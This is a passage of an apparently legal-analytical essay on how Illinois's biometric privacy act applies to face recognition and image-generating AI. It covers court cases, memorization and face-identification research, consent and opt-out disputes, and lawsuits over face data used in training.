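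Apple won on the face crops, presumably because a cropped photograph is still a photograph, and Rosenstengel removed the subclass whose claim depended on them. She left three questions for trial:

- whether a faceprint is a scan of face geometry;
- whether it can identify a person;
- whether Apple controls the faceprints that stay on customers' devices.

### Does a neural network measure geometry?

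Apple's trial may be the first to decide whether a system that does not measure facial landmarks still scans face geometry under the Act, a question courts have avoided. Maatman, Donoho and Zmick point out in *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* that face recognition systems in 2008 worked from landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. Modern systems do not record such measurements. In 2018 the judge in the Facebook case called the question "a quintessential dispute of fact for the jury", but Facebook settled before trial.

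The three lawyers, who advise companies, suggest that *Martell* will make it harder to sue over modern face recognition, because the numbers such systems produce resemble PhotoDNA's. The resemblance is superficial, since a PhotoDNA hash matches only copies of the same picture. The lawyers' point about landmarks is more serious. Even Chang, who ruled against Google, defined an identifier as a set of measurements, and nobody can identify any one of Apple's 128 numbers as, say, the distance between the eyes.

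The better view is still that these vectors count as biometric identifiers. Two photographs of the same woman in different light and clothes produce similar vectors mainly because her face has the same shape in both, so the vectors must reflect that shape. An expert could test this by altering the proportions of a face in a picture and measuring how much the vector changes. The opposite reading would limit the act to outdated systems, even though the legislature expected the technology to change. A jury might disagree, particularly if it hears a witness like McCoy and no one rebuts him.

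### A test for any system

No court has set out the whole test in one place, but these cases suggest three questions to ask about any system that processes pictures of people:

1. Does it measure the face, and not just the picture?
2. Can the result identify the person, either alone or together with other information the company has?
3. Does the company itself control the result?

In most federal courts in Illinois, a "no" to any of these questions is likely to defeat a claim under section 15(b), though some judges would skip the question about identification.

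| System | Measures the face? | Can identify the person? | Company controls the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos (*Rivera*) | Yes, if the complaint was right | Yes, if the complaint was right | Google did not dispute it |
| Facebook signatures of non-users (*Zellmer*) | Left open | No | Left open |
| PhotoDNA on X (*Martell*) | No facts to show it | No facts to show it | Left open |
| Samsung Gallery | Assumed on appeal | Assumed on appeal; the trial judge thought not | No |
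| Apple faceprints in iCloud | For trial | For trial | Yes |
| Clearview | Yes, with some room for argument | Yes | Yes |

Clearview meets every part of the test. In the ACLU's case, Judge Meyerson worked from allegations that the system recorded details such as the shape of the cheekbones and the distances between eyes, nose and ears. The company actually uses a neural network, so it could raise the objection about geometry at trial, but it would have to explain how its product finds the same face across billions of pictures without measuring faces.

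Facebook could not identify Zellmer from his face signature because it had nothing to compare the signature with. Clearview, by contrast, links each vector it stores to a web page that often names the person. A plaintiff would have the hardest case if she appeared only in the background of a stranger's holiday picture, on a page that does not mention her. Clearview could argue that it cannot tell who she is, but that argument would fail once the database also held a picture of her from a page that names her, because a search would return both.

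Control is the easiest part to establish against Clearview because it computes and stores the vectors itself, whereas Microsoft could argue in *Bhavilai* that it had supplied a tool for others to use. Clearview's customers are in a better position than Clearview under the Samsung decision because they never hold a vector.

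## What an image model takes from the faces it is trained on

Clearview computes a vector for every face so that it can find that face again. A developer training an image model wants software that can draw, edit or describe pictures. The developer can build it without computing a facial vector for anyone. Developers sometimes compute such vectors during development, mostly to find out who is in their data. The finished model may be able to recognize or draw some of the people in its training pictures.

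A law could target holding the photographs, being able to match faces, or producing a likeness. Matching faces means telling whether two pictures show the same person or putting a name to a face, and a likeness is a new picture that looks like a particular person. Clearview holds photographs and matches faces but does not produce likenesses. BIPA excludes photographs and has no rule about likenesses, so someone who sues an image model's developer under it has to identify a face scan at one of the stages below.

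| Stage | What the software computes | A vector for each face? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and blurring faces | A box around each face | No |
| Checking who is in the data | Facial vectors, to compare with reference photographs | Yes |
| Training an image generator | Estimates of noise, then small changes to shared weights | No |
| Training an image-text encoder | One vector for each whole picture | Not for the face alone |
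| Storing the finished weights | Nothing new | No, though some faces can be redrawn from the weights |
| Processing a user's picture | Depends on the product | Possible but not necessary |

### Preparing the pictures

Developers train image models on pictures paired with captions, which are often the short descriptions that websites attach to the pictures. One of the largest public collections is CommonPool, released in April 2023 for research. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the curators took picture links from web archives covering 2014 to 2022, downloaded the pictures, filtered out offensive ones, ran a face detector over the rest and removed duplicates. That left 12.8 billion pairs. The curators published only a table of web addresses and captions, so anyone who uses CommonPool has to scrape the pictures again.

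The table also gives the position of each detected face. The download program uses these positions to blur faces, but users can switch the blurring off or use the positions to cut the faces out. A box around a face is probably too little to count as a scan of face geometry. Some detectors also mark the eyes, nose and mouth, which would give a plaintiff a better argument.

Hong and colleagues tested the blurring by running a second face detector, made by Amazon, on 100,000 of the pictures. They looked at the 1,445 in which only Amazon's software had found a face. Of these, 854 showed real people, and the rest were drawings or mistakes. At that rate, the full collection contains about 109 million pictures of people whose faces the default settings leave unblurred, with a range of 100 to 119 million. The researchers consider this estimate a lower bound. Most of the missed faces covered fewer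 than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognize. Others were sharp, and 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name.

The curators' detector found a face in about a quarter of CommonPool's pictures. Even allowing for false detections, the dataset probably links to between two and three billion pictures of faces, nearly as many as Clearview had in its database in early 2020.

Hong and colleagues also found credit cards, driver's licenses, passports and birth certificates in a random sample of 12.8 million pairs. They confirmed that 168 résumés in the sample belonged to real people, and estimated that the whole collection contains at least 136,000. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so it is unclear which commercial models used CommonPool. But CommonPool overlaps heavily with an older collection, LAION-5B, and the developers of the image generators Stable Diffusion,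 Midjourney and Imagen have disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B.

People compute facial vectors when they want to know whose faces are in the training data. For *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) ran face recognition on 2.8 million training pictures to look for celebrities. For *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) used a face-matching network to count pictures of famous people in Stable Diffusion's training data. A company might do the same to remove someone who has asked to be left out, but it would have to compute vectors for the other people in the pictures it searched. This stage looks more like what Clearview does than any other, so a developer that tries to protect people this way may take on more risk under BIPA than one that never checks.

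### Learning to remove noise

Many image generators are diffusion models. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, explain that these are essentially programs for removing noise from pictures. Training repeats the same steps for each picture:

1. The software picks a noise level at random. A number called a sets the level, from 1 for a clean picture down to 0 for pure noise.
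2. It mixes random noise into the picture, so that a pixel with value x becomes √a × x + √(1 − a) × n, where n is the noise for that pixel.
3. The network receives the noisy picture and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise.
4. The software squares the difference between the estimate and the real noise.
5. It changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, very slightly in the direction that makes this error smaller.

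For a pixel with value 0.80, a noise level of a = 0.64 and noise of 0.50, the noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.94. If the network estimates the noise at 0.30, the error is (0.50 − 0.30)² = 0.04, and the software adjusts the weights so that the next estimate would be a little closer to 0.50. To draw a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to remove some of it, guided by the user's text.

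This procedure never compares two people or tries to identify who is in the picture. The pixels of a face count the same as the pixels of the wall behind it. The network computes many intermediate numbers that depend on the face, but the software can discard them before it moves on. A plaintiff might compare them to Facebook's short-lived face signatures, but diffusion training does not push the intermediate numbers to be similar for two photographs of the same person.

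The finished model is also too small to hold a vector for everyone. The version of Stable Diffusion that Nasr and colleagues studied has 890 million weights and was trained on 160 million pictures, which is fewer than six weights per picture. Clearview uses 512 numbers per face, so storing a vector for one face in each picture would take about 92 times as many numbers as the model has weights. But training does not spread the weights evenly across the pictures, and the model can reproduce some of them almost exactly.

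### Copies of training photographs

To look for such copies, Nasr and colleagues took the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in all. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected that the model had memorized a picture and compared the images with the originals. They found 109 near-copies, 58% of which had a recognizable person as the main subject. One was the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz's profile photograph from Wikipedia, which the model reproduced when they entered her name.

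Most of the copied pictures had appeared at least 100 times in the training data, partly because the researchers had searched for repeated pictures. They also tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures and recovered none from Stable Diffusion. From Imagen, Google's larger model, they recovered three of 500 unusual pictures, each of which had appeared only once in training. A model can therefore copy a picture that was posted only once, although copying is rare.

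More recent work suggests that pictures memorized by earlier models are harder to get from newer ones. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) includes a test of Stable Diffusion 3.0 on 500 prompts known to draw out memorized pictures. Only 39 produced an image similar enough to a training picture to count as a copy. Researchers had compiled the prompts for earlier versions, so the test would miss anything that only version 3.0 had memorized.

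These tests measure whether a model copies particular photographs, not whether it can produce a person's likeness. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a new, recognizable picture of him. They did not count it as a copy because it was not close to any single training photograph.

### How many pictures a likeness takes

Verma and colleagues tried to find out how many training pictures of a person an image generator needs before it can draw them. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, some of whom appeared rarely in Stable Diffusion's training data and others often. For each person they generated 1,000 pictures from the name and used a face-matching network to compare them with real photographs. People with few training pictures scored close to zero. The scores jumped at a certain number of pictures:

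| Stable Diffusion version | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 pictures | 234 pictures |
| 2.1 | 527 pictures | 369 pictures |

The politicians probably needed fewer pictures because more of theirs showed them alone. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 pictures but was alone in only six, and the model drew her poorly. Fifteen volunteers also rated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgments agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time.

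The thresholds are rough because the researchers compared different people with each other. Ideally, they would have trained the model repeatedly with different numbers of pictures of the same person, but that would cost millions of dollars. Counting a person's pictures is also difficult. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception because the model drew her well from only 172 pictures, but the researchers then found 12,177 more under the older spelling of her name, Thandie.

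*NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) found the same divide between famous and obscure people in newer generators. The study used the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages and a similar made-up name for each, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. Four models, two from the Stable Diffusion XL family and two from the Flux family, drew four pictures for every name. If a model has memorized a face, the four pictures tend to show the same person. Otherwise, the faces vary more and look like those it draws for other unfamiliar names.

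A simple program could use such clues to tell real names from invented ones 79% of the time for the basic Stable Diffusion XL model, and 90% of the time for the more famous half of the list. For the least famous tenth, the program did about as well as guessing on all four models. Even these people had Wikipedia pages, so an ordinary Illinois resident is probably even less likely to be memorized. The finished generator may contain no usable evidence that the developer ever had her picture. To bring a BIPA claim, she would need to find out how the developer prepared and checked its data.

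### Linking faces to names

Many image generators interpret the user's text with part of an image-text encoder, the best known of which is OpenAI's CLIP. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training makes each picture's list more similar to its own caption's list and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch.

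Training an image encoder to match photographs with their captions resembles the training of Google's FaceNet, with captions in place of identities. If hundreds of captions contain the same name, training moves the encoder's representations of that person's pictures toward those of similar captions, and the encoder can learn to recognize the face as a by-product.

Hintersdorf and colleagues tested whether a CLIP model can be used to tell whose photographs it was trained on. They gave each model up to 30 photographs of a person and had it match each photograph to one of 1,000 names, repeating the test with 21 phrases such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If, with at least one phrase, the model matched most of the photographs to the right name, they concluded that the person was in the training data.

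Researchers tested a set of models trained on 400 million image-text pairs. On average, the models identified at least 69% of the 144 actors who each appeared in fewer than 300 pairs. They never picked the right name for the eight actors who were not in the data, but eight people are too few to give a reliable error rate.

For a more controlled experiment, the researchers trained 18 models of their own on 2.8 million image-caption pairs, adding the names of 100 celebrities to a known number of captions. With 75 pictures of each celebrity, the models identified more than 95% of them, and wrongly identified fewer than 2% of another 100 celebrities whose pictures had been left out. One of the models identified about two in three celebrities with ten pictures of each, and about one in four with a single picture of each.

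The ten pictures are not comparable to the 234 that Stable Diffusion needed to draw a politician. Ten in 2.8 million is one picture in 280,000, while 234 in the 2.3 billion used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion is about one in ten million. Choosing from 1,000 names is also much easier than drawing a face.

CLIP computes a vector for every training picture, which gives a plaintiff more to cite as biometric data than a diffusion model does. The vector describes the whole scene, like the PhotoDNA hash in *Martell*, but unlike the hash it can help recognize a person in a new picture. The vector that CLIP computes from a typed name may resemble a stored face template even more, since for a person who is often photographed it lies near the vectors for pictures of their face. But it does not exist until someone types the name, so it would be hard to argue that the developer "collected"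 it.

Captions matter as much as pictures here. The publishers of the 2.8 million pairs had replaced names with general words such as "actor", and the researchers had to put names back to run their experiment. A developer that strips names from its captions but keeps the photographs removes the main way a model learns what a named person looks like.

### Comparing two faces

General-purpose models, which answer questions about pictures as well as text, can also compare two faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, gave pairs of face pictures to 27 models with downloadable weights and asked whether both pictures showed the same person. Each test had 6,000 pairs, half of them matching, so guessing would score 50%. The table compares Qwen2-VL-7B, the model with the best average, to a dedicated face-matching network.

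| Test | Qwen2-VL-7B | Dedicated network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web photographs | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| Photographs taken 30 years apart | 66.0% | 98.3% |
| White faces | 76.7% | 99.3% |
| African faces | 60.4% | 98.3% |

On the ordinary photographs, the general-purpose model made about 40 times as many mistakes. Many of the other models did no better than guessing. Even the best would be useless for searching a large database. If it wrongly matched strangers 5% of the time, a search of a billion faces would return 50 million false matches.

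General-purpose models may still be able to match faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could not test commercial models, because the licenses on the photographs did not allow it, and the models they did test are now old. They also found that extra training on faces improved one model's results, so a company that wanted its model to match faces better could probably train it to do so. In 2024, Biometric Update reported that Robin Kramer, a psychologist at the University of Lincoln in England, had tried OpenAI's GPT-4 on a standard face-matching test and others designed for people, and that it did as well as people or better.

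### Naming people, and refusing to

A model can name a celebrity in a photograph without recognizing the face. *Mandela-Bench* (Bao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on edited famous photographs. It included a public figure only if Kimi-K3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, could name the person from a portrait without any background, so some models can identify people by their faces. But when the researchers replaced the public figure's face in 132 famous photographs with an artificial one, Kimi-K3 still named the original person 62% of the time, and the highest rate for any model was 73%. In a photograph of John F. Kennedy with a different face, one model classified the face as not Kennedy's when it appeared alone but still identified the man in the full photograph as Kennedy.

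The models had evidently memorized the photographs and were identifying the person from the scene. A test that uses only famous pictures will therefore overstate how well a model recognizes faces. If a plaintiff produced a screenshot of a model naming someone, the developer could argue that the model had recognized the podium or the clothes. The plaintiff could counter by showing that the model also names the person in an unpublished photograph taken against a blank wall.

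Refusals make it harder to measure a model's ability to recognize people. In *MMPB* (2025), a test of whether models can recognize particular people and things from example pictures, GPT-4o answered "Unknown" when asked whether a person was in a picture, even after receiving a labeled photograph of them. *MMPB* says that the model has the ability, but that developers train such models to avoid identifying people, for privacy and legal reasons. That is plausible, especially since Kramer had found GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, good at matching faces, but the "Unknown" answers do not show how often GPT-4o would have been right.

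A model's refusal to name people may be a weak defense under BIPA, because the judges in *Zellmer* and one of the Apple rulings asked whether the company could identify people, not whether it did. A model that refuses to name someone may still be able to identify them. The developer would do better to argue that its model never scans face geometry.

### Pictures that users upload

A developer also handles faces after training, when users upload photographs to edit or ask about. Editing tools have to preserve the person's appearance. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the September 2026 version of its image generator retains more of the details when a user changes a picture's setting or style. To do this, the software must convert the picture into numbers from which it can redraw the face. It does not need to compare those numbers with anyone else's or keep them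 once the user has the result.

Safety checks process the picture too. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, the previous major version, OpenAI uses a separate model to check every text and image a user sends to the generator. The new version's safeguards build on that system. A check for nudity or violence can work from the whole picture, but one that blocked pictures of particular people by their faces would have to compute a facial vector from each upload and compare it with stored ones, as Facebook's Tag Suggestions did.

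Users can also train a model further on a few pictures of one person, so that it can draw someone it could not draw before. The thresholds of several hundred pictures do not apply to this fine-tuning. People share the fine-tuned models online, and *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) presents a method for recovering the pictures used to fine-tune them.

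An image model adjusted to draw one particular person is the closest thing in image generation to a file on that person's face, and its maker usually knows who the person is. But its purpose is to produce a likeness. If the maker never computed a facial vector, a court would have to decide whether adjusting the model's weights in this way counts as scanning the geometry of the person's face.

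## Notice and consent for people the company has never met

If any of these steps counts as a face scan, BIPA requires the developer to get a written release from the person in the picture first. A company can easily get releases from its own employees or customers, but it usually has no way to ask strangers whose pictures it copies from the web.

### How consent works with known users

A warehouse that wants its workers to clock in with a face scanner must first tell each worker in writing that it will collect a scan of their face, that it will use the scan to record working hours, and how long it will keep the scan. The worker then signs, on paper or on a screen. The employer may make signing a condition of the job, so the law guarantees workers information more than a real choice.

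An app can do the same the first time someone opens it. According to a court opinion on FindLaw, the plaintiffs who sued Samsung over its Gallery app alleged that the company had no written retention policy, never told users in writing that the app collected face data, never explained how it collected and stored the data, and never got a release. One extra setup screen and a page on Samsung's website could have supplied all of this.

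A setup screen reaches only the person using the phone. YouTube's Face Blur tool, launched in 2012, lets people hide faces in the videos they upload, and many of those faces belong to someone else. Nathan Colombo sued over Face Blur and a second tool, Thumbnail Generator, on behalf of Illinois residents, and a federal court in California refused to dismiss the claims (*Marschke v. YouTube LLC*, 2023, via CounselStack). YouTube could easily ask an uploader for a release, but it has no way to ask a passerby whose face the uploader wants to blur to protect that passerby.

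### Why the rule bans Clearview's product

If Clearview copies a photograph of a woman at a street fair from a stranger's blog, it cannot lawfully scan her face until it finds out who she is, tells her in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep it, and gets her signed release. The quickest way to identify her would be to run her face through the database, but that scan also requires her release. The blogger's permission would not be enough, because only the woman or her authorized representative can sign.

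Clearview could try to contact some people, since it saves links to the social media profiles where it finds pictures. But the owner of a profile is often not the only person in its photographs, and few people would agree to a face scan for a police search engine. If one person in a hundred signed, a search would fail about 99 times in 100. The police value the product because it includes people who would never agree to be in it, so requiring Clearview to get consent amounts to banning the product. Clearview's opt-out form for Illinois residents does not meet the requirement, because it comes after the scan.

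In *Zellmer*, the Ninth Circuit rejected companies' argument that legislators can't have meant to require the impossible, namely notice to and consent from people a company has never met. Clearview can in any case comply by not scanning their faces. The wording of the act supports the court, though the legislature never debated a ban on face search engines.

### A training set with billions of faces

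The same rule is much less of an obstacle to a developer of image models. Clearview's product depends on facial vectors, but a developer can train an image generator without computing any. Assuming that facial vectors are biometric identifiers, the developer would need releases to lawfully use face matching to check who is in the data.

A developer that wanted releases would have even less information than Clearview for finding the people in its photographs. CommonPool's table holds little more than a web address and a caption for each picture. Only about 6% of the pictures that researchers checked for missed faces of real people came with a name, and even a name is not enough to find someone, because many people share it.

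The developer also does not know who lives in Illinois. If one face in 200 belongs to an Illinois resident, a collection of 2.5 billion face pictures includes 12.5 million pictures of Illinois residents. The ACLU's criticism of Clearview's location filters applies here too, because most websites strip location data from photographs. A developer that wants to compute vectors for any of the pictures therefore has to treat everyone as an Illinois resident or risk violating the Act.

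This is one way a state law comes to govern companies nationwide. Ferrero (2025) writes in the University of Chicago Law Review that businesses have changed their practices solely to avoid liability under BIPA, and that judges across the country have ruled on many of the several thousand lawsuits filed since 2018.

In practice the developer may still take the risk, because it can argue that the scanning happened outside Illinois and because most of the people pictured will never learn of it. Even those who suspect a company used their pictures may struggle to prove it. Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims* reports that Meta makes this argument in a suit over its own training data.

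Not everyone in a scraped dataset is anonymous, though, and a company has a weaker excuse for not seeking consent when it knows whom to ask. Two lawsuits from May 2026 raise this issue for voices. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) reports that journalists and podcasters sued the chipmaker for allegedly taking their voiceprints from public recordings to build voice products. Podcasters usually give their names and want listeners to be able to reach them.

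The other suit is against ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices. Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026), from the firm that leads the Clearview class action, alleges that the company set up a way to get consent from celebrities but had none for the working voice professionals whose voiceprints went into its models. The complaint also argues that ElevenLabs concedes in its own privacy policy that the data may be biometric. If so, the company would find it hard to say that it did not know the law might apply.

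### Photobucket and consent by silence

A developer can avoid scraping by licensing pictures from a company that already has a relationship with the people who uploaded them. Photobucket, a photo storage site, has about 13 billion images. Most of its users left after it raised its prices in 2017, but it kept their pictures.

In 2024 Photobucket's chief executive announced plans to license its archive for training image generators and building face recognition databases, according to the complaint as summarized in Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*. Photobucket then emailed its old users that they could let it use their photographs or have them deleted. It treated anyone who did not opt out within 45 days of July 22 as having agreed. Even users who clicked the link to delete their accounts first had to go through the new terms, according to *Photobucket's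 Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* on Eric Goldman's blog.

Photobucket's new policy claimed the right to "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" users' biometric information. Section 15(c) of BIPA forbids this in almost exactly the same words and has no exception for consent, so a signed release from every Illinois user would not have made the sale of their face scans lawful. BIPA would not have stopped Photobucket from selling the photographs themselves.

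Mac Pierce, a Chicago artist, and three others sued in federal court in Colorado in late 2024. Courthouse News' *Photobucket users and subjects sue to stop images from being sold* reports that they wanted to represent millions of users as well as people who appear in users' pictures. The second group never had accounts and had no way to opt out. The plaintiffs asked the judge to stop the licensing and award up to $5,000 for each intentional violation.

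Photobucket (2025) argued in its motion to dismiss that the plaintiffs alleged only a desire to license a limited subset of the pictures, and were suing over speculation about its "hopes" and "plans". The plaintiffs pointed to emails warning that Pierce's photographs might already have been sold for AI training.

On March 10, 2026, Judge Philip Brimmer held in *Pierce v. Photobucket* that the plaintiffs had standing to seek an order against Photobucket but not damages, presumably because they had not shown that it had sold anything. He then considered whether each plaintiff had accepted the 2024 terms, which required users to take disputes to a private arbitrator.

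| Plaintiff | Last used the site | Did the 2024 terms apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Pierce | 2014 | No | Leaving pictures on the site is not "continued use" |
| Valerie Cumming | 2013 at the latest | No | She had not used the site since the change |
| Niki Hughes | 2011 at the latest | Yes | Her 2006 terms advised her to check for changes, and she did not opt out |
| Sean Hughes | Never had an account | No | He was not a party to any of the terms; Niki Hughes had uploaded pictures of him |

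The ruling against Niki Hughes assumes that a sensible person would still check a website's terms 13 years after they stopped using it. Eric Goldman's blog called this "wild" and saw no meaningful difference between her case and that of Pierce, whose terms also included an instruction to check them regularly. Different state laws governed the two contracts, and Hughes admitted receiving emails about the change, but the blog did not find either distinction persuasive.

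The judge sent most of Hughes's case to arbitration and paused the rest until the arbitration ends, including her copyright-related claim, which the arbitration clause excludes. He also closed the case administratively, which takes it off his active list but lets any party ask to reopen it for good cause, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In complex decision, Judge Brimmer administratively closes lawsuit v. Photobucket* (2026). The title of Olshan's alert, which says the court allowed the claims to proceed, is therefore misleading.

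Brimmer was deciding who had accepted a contract, and he did not rule on whether silence can be a release under BIPA. It almost certainly cannot, because the act requires informed written consent, and a person who never opened an email has not signed anything, even electronically. Niki Hughes may have given up her right to a jury by doing nothing, but she would not have given up control of her face data under BIPA that way.

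Sean Hughes's position matters most for scraped photographs because he is a stranger to Photobucket, and under the judge's reasoning the company cannot bind him through its terms. A developer that licenses a photo archive gets, at best, the consent of the people who uploaded the pictures.

### Pictures that users upload of themselves

Three lawsuits from 2026 concern people who gave their own photographs to an AI company. The company could have asked these people for a release, and the plaintiffs claim that it either did not ask or left out required information.

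John Adams, an Illinois resident, uploaded a close-up of his face to Google's Gemini in late 2025 and asked for a professional profile picture with a suit and tidier hair. He has sued Google in Cook County Circuit Court, according to the radio station Cities 92.9. He alleges that Google scanned his face without written consent and did not properly explain how it would collect, store, use and destroy the scan. He wants to represent potentially thousands of Illinois users. Google had not responded to the complaint when the station reported on it.

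In a similar case, Cesar Padilla alleges that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, collected and kept users' faceprints without their written consent. He uploaded selfies and asked for images that included a professional headshot, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* reports that he filed the proposed class action in federal court in Illinois. The case began around early October 2026.

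**Claude.** The suit against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, concerns an identity check, not picture editing. The Russian trade site Sostav.ru's *Claude обвинили в незаконном сборе биометрических данных пользователей* (2026) relays the allegations from a MediaPost report. Jose Enrique Ortiz Colon says that Anthropic made him upload his driver's license to get back into his account, then photographed him with his device's camera. He alleges that Anthropic did not tell him beforehand how long it would keep the data or when it would destroy them. He also wants to represent other Illinois residents. The report appeared on November 19, so this case is at an even earlier stage.

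Adams and Padilla wanted the companies to process their pictures, which will probably make them less sympathetic to a jury. Their willingness is not a defense, because BIPA requires a written release even from people who hand over their data voluntarily. Google and SpaceXAI could argue that users agreed by accepting the terms of service, but those terms would have to state that the company collects a face scan, why, and for how long.

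A better argument for both companies is that editing a face does not require scanning its geometry. The other parts of the test from the earlier cases favor the plaintiffs. The companies probably know who the user is from the account, as CVS did once its customers had typed in their names, and they control the result if they process the picture on their own servers.

Anthropic would find it harder to argue that no face scan took place. Constantin (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, that Anthropic would require some users to submit identity documents and selfies. Under the policy, according to Sostav.ru, the company may use face geometry to verify identity. Ortiz Colon's case may therefore depend on whether the notice gave a retention period. The act requires one, and he says the policy omits it, though Anthropic could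 easily add one.

Users of all these products can also upload pictures of their friends, but they cannot consent on their friends' behalf. AI meeting assistants raise the same problem because they pick up the voices of everyone on the call, not only the customer who invited them. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy* describes a suit that a plaintiff named Cruz brought against the maker of one such assistant, Fireflies.AI, under BIPA's rules on consent and disclosure.

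### Muse Image and the argument over opting out

On July 7, 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image generator. In its announcement, which Marketing Edge republished, Meta invited people to add Instagram profiles to their pictures by typing @ and the account's name. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, this worked for any adult's public account. Meta did not notify owners when someone used their account this way, and owners who objected had to opt out.

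The reaction was quick. Public Citizen, which had also represented the objectors in the Clearview class action, called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. The talent agency CAA wanted "clear, documented consent" before anyone used a person's likeness. According to *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out and said that anything less than a conspicuous opt-in was unacceptable. *Instagram Users Raise Privacy Concerns Over Meta's AI Image Tool* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some users said the opt-out switch had turned itself back on.

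Meta withdrew the feature on July 10, saying in an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) that it had meant to give people control over whether others could reference their public content, but that the feature had "missed the mark".

BIPA may not have applied to the feature, since the act has no rule about likenesses. But Muse Image is a useful test of opt-out because Meta, unlike Clearview, could have asked for consent by sending every Instagram account owner a yes-or-no question.

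Companies prefer opt-out because most people never answer requests for consent. Photobucket had over 100 million registered users at its peak, with about 130 pictures each. If 5% of them answered an email and half of those refused, opt-in would let the company use the pictures of 2.5 million people, about 325 million images. Opt-out would let it use those of 97.5 million people, nearly 12.7 billion images. The users' answers are the same in both cases, and the difference comes entirely from the 95% who didn't reply.

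Developers can make a reasonable case for an opt-out approach to training. Asking everyone in a scraped dataset is impossible, and a model trained only on people who say yes might work worse for everyone else. One person's picture usually has very little effect on the finished model, so requiring a signature for each may seem excessive. People can still object, and the developer can leave their pictures out of the next training run. Meta also said Muse Image had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people.

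The main weakness of the case for opt-outs is that people can only opt out of something they know about. Meta's users had to learn about Muse Image from the news, and people in scraped datasets usually never find out they are included. Opting out by name misses pictures without captions, and opting out by face requires the developer to scan the person's face and the faces in its collection, which in Illinois requires written consent from everyone scanned.

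The argument about small effects also does not apply to a feature like Muse Image, which used a chosen person's pictures to make new ones of them. Opt-in is the fairer rule there, because the effect on the person is large and the company knows whom to ask. Asking the account owner would still miss some people whose faces Muse Image could have used. Someone without an Instagram account may appear in a friend's public photographs, and only the friend could opt out.

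## Lawsuits over face images used as training data

Since January 2020, people have been suing under BIPA over pictures of themselves in training sets. No judge in these cases has yet decided whether training an image model on someone's face violates the act. Several cases ended before a judge reached that question, because the company had done nothing important in Illinois or because the plaintiff could not show that it had used his picture. Clearview was easier to sue on both points, because it had hundreds of customers in Illinois and its product finds a person's pictures on request.

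### IBM's million Flickr pictures

In 2014 Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, released a dataset of about 100 million pictures uploaded over the previous ten years. IBM researchers used one million of them to build Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to make face recognition fairer, because systems at the time made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin.

IBM's software described each face in ten ways, including distances and ratios between its parts, symmetry, skin color, and predicted age and gender. The company gave the results free to researchers who promised not to use them commercially or to identify anyone. Distances measured on a face are about as close to "face geometry" as software measurements can be, though some later judges would have asked whether those distances could identify anybody.

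Tim Janecyk, who photographs people on the streets of Chicago, sued IBM in the same week that the first plaintiff sued Clearview, according to Perkins Coie's *New Biometrics Lawsuits Signal Potential Legal Risks in AI* (2020). Steven Vance, another Illinois resident with a Flickr account, sued IBM separately. The two men then together sued Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had all obtained the dataset.

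Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reports that in 2020 Judge Charles Kocoras let most of Vance's case against IBM continue. He rejected IBM's argument about the photograph exclusion and thought it too early to decide whether the act could apply to work done outside Illinois. The location of the work would have been IBM's best defense later on, because its researchers had worked in New York and kept the data on servers there. The case probably ended in a settlement. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* observes that in the cases in this group that did not settle, the plaintiffs lost once the evidence came in.

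### Where a violation happens

BIPA covers only events that took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, because its text does not clearly extend further. Judges look at all the circumstances, such as where the company got and scanned the data and whether it dealt with the plaintiff in Illinois, so a plaintiff's residence in the state is not enough by itself.

After both sides had handed over their evidence in the case against Microsoft, Vance and Janecyk could prove that IBM had used their pictures, because the dataset linked to the photographs on Flickr. It included at least 61 of the nearly 19,000 photographs that Vance had posted publicly, and 24 of Janecyk's 1,669. But they could not prove that Microsoft had done anything in Illinois.

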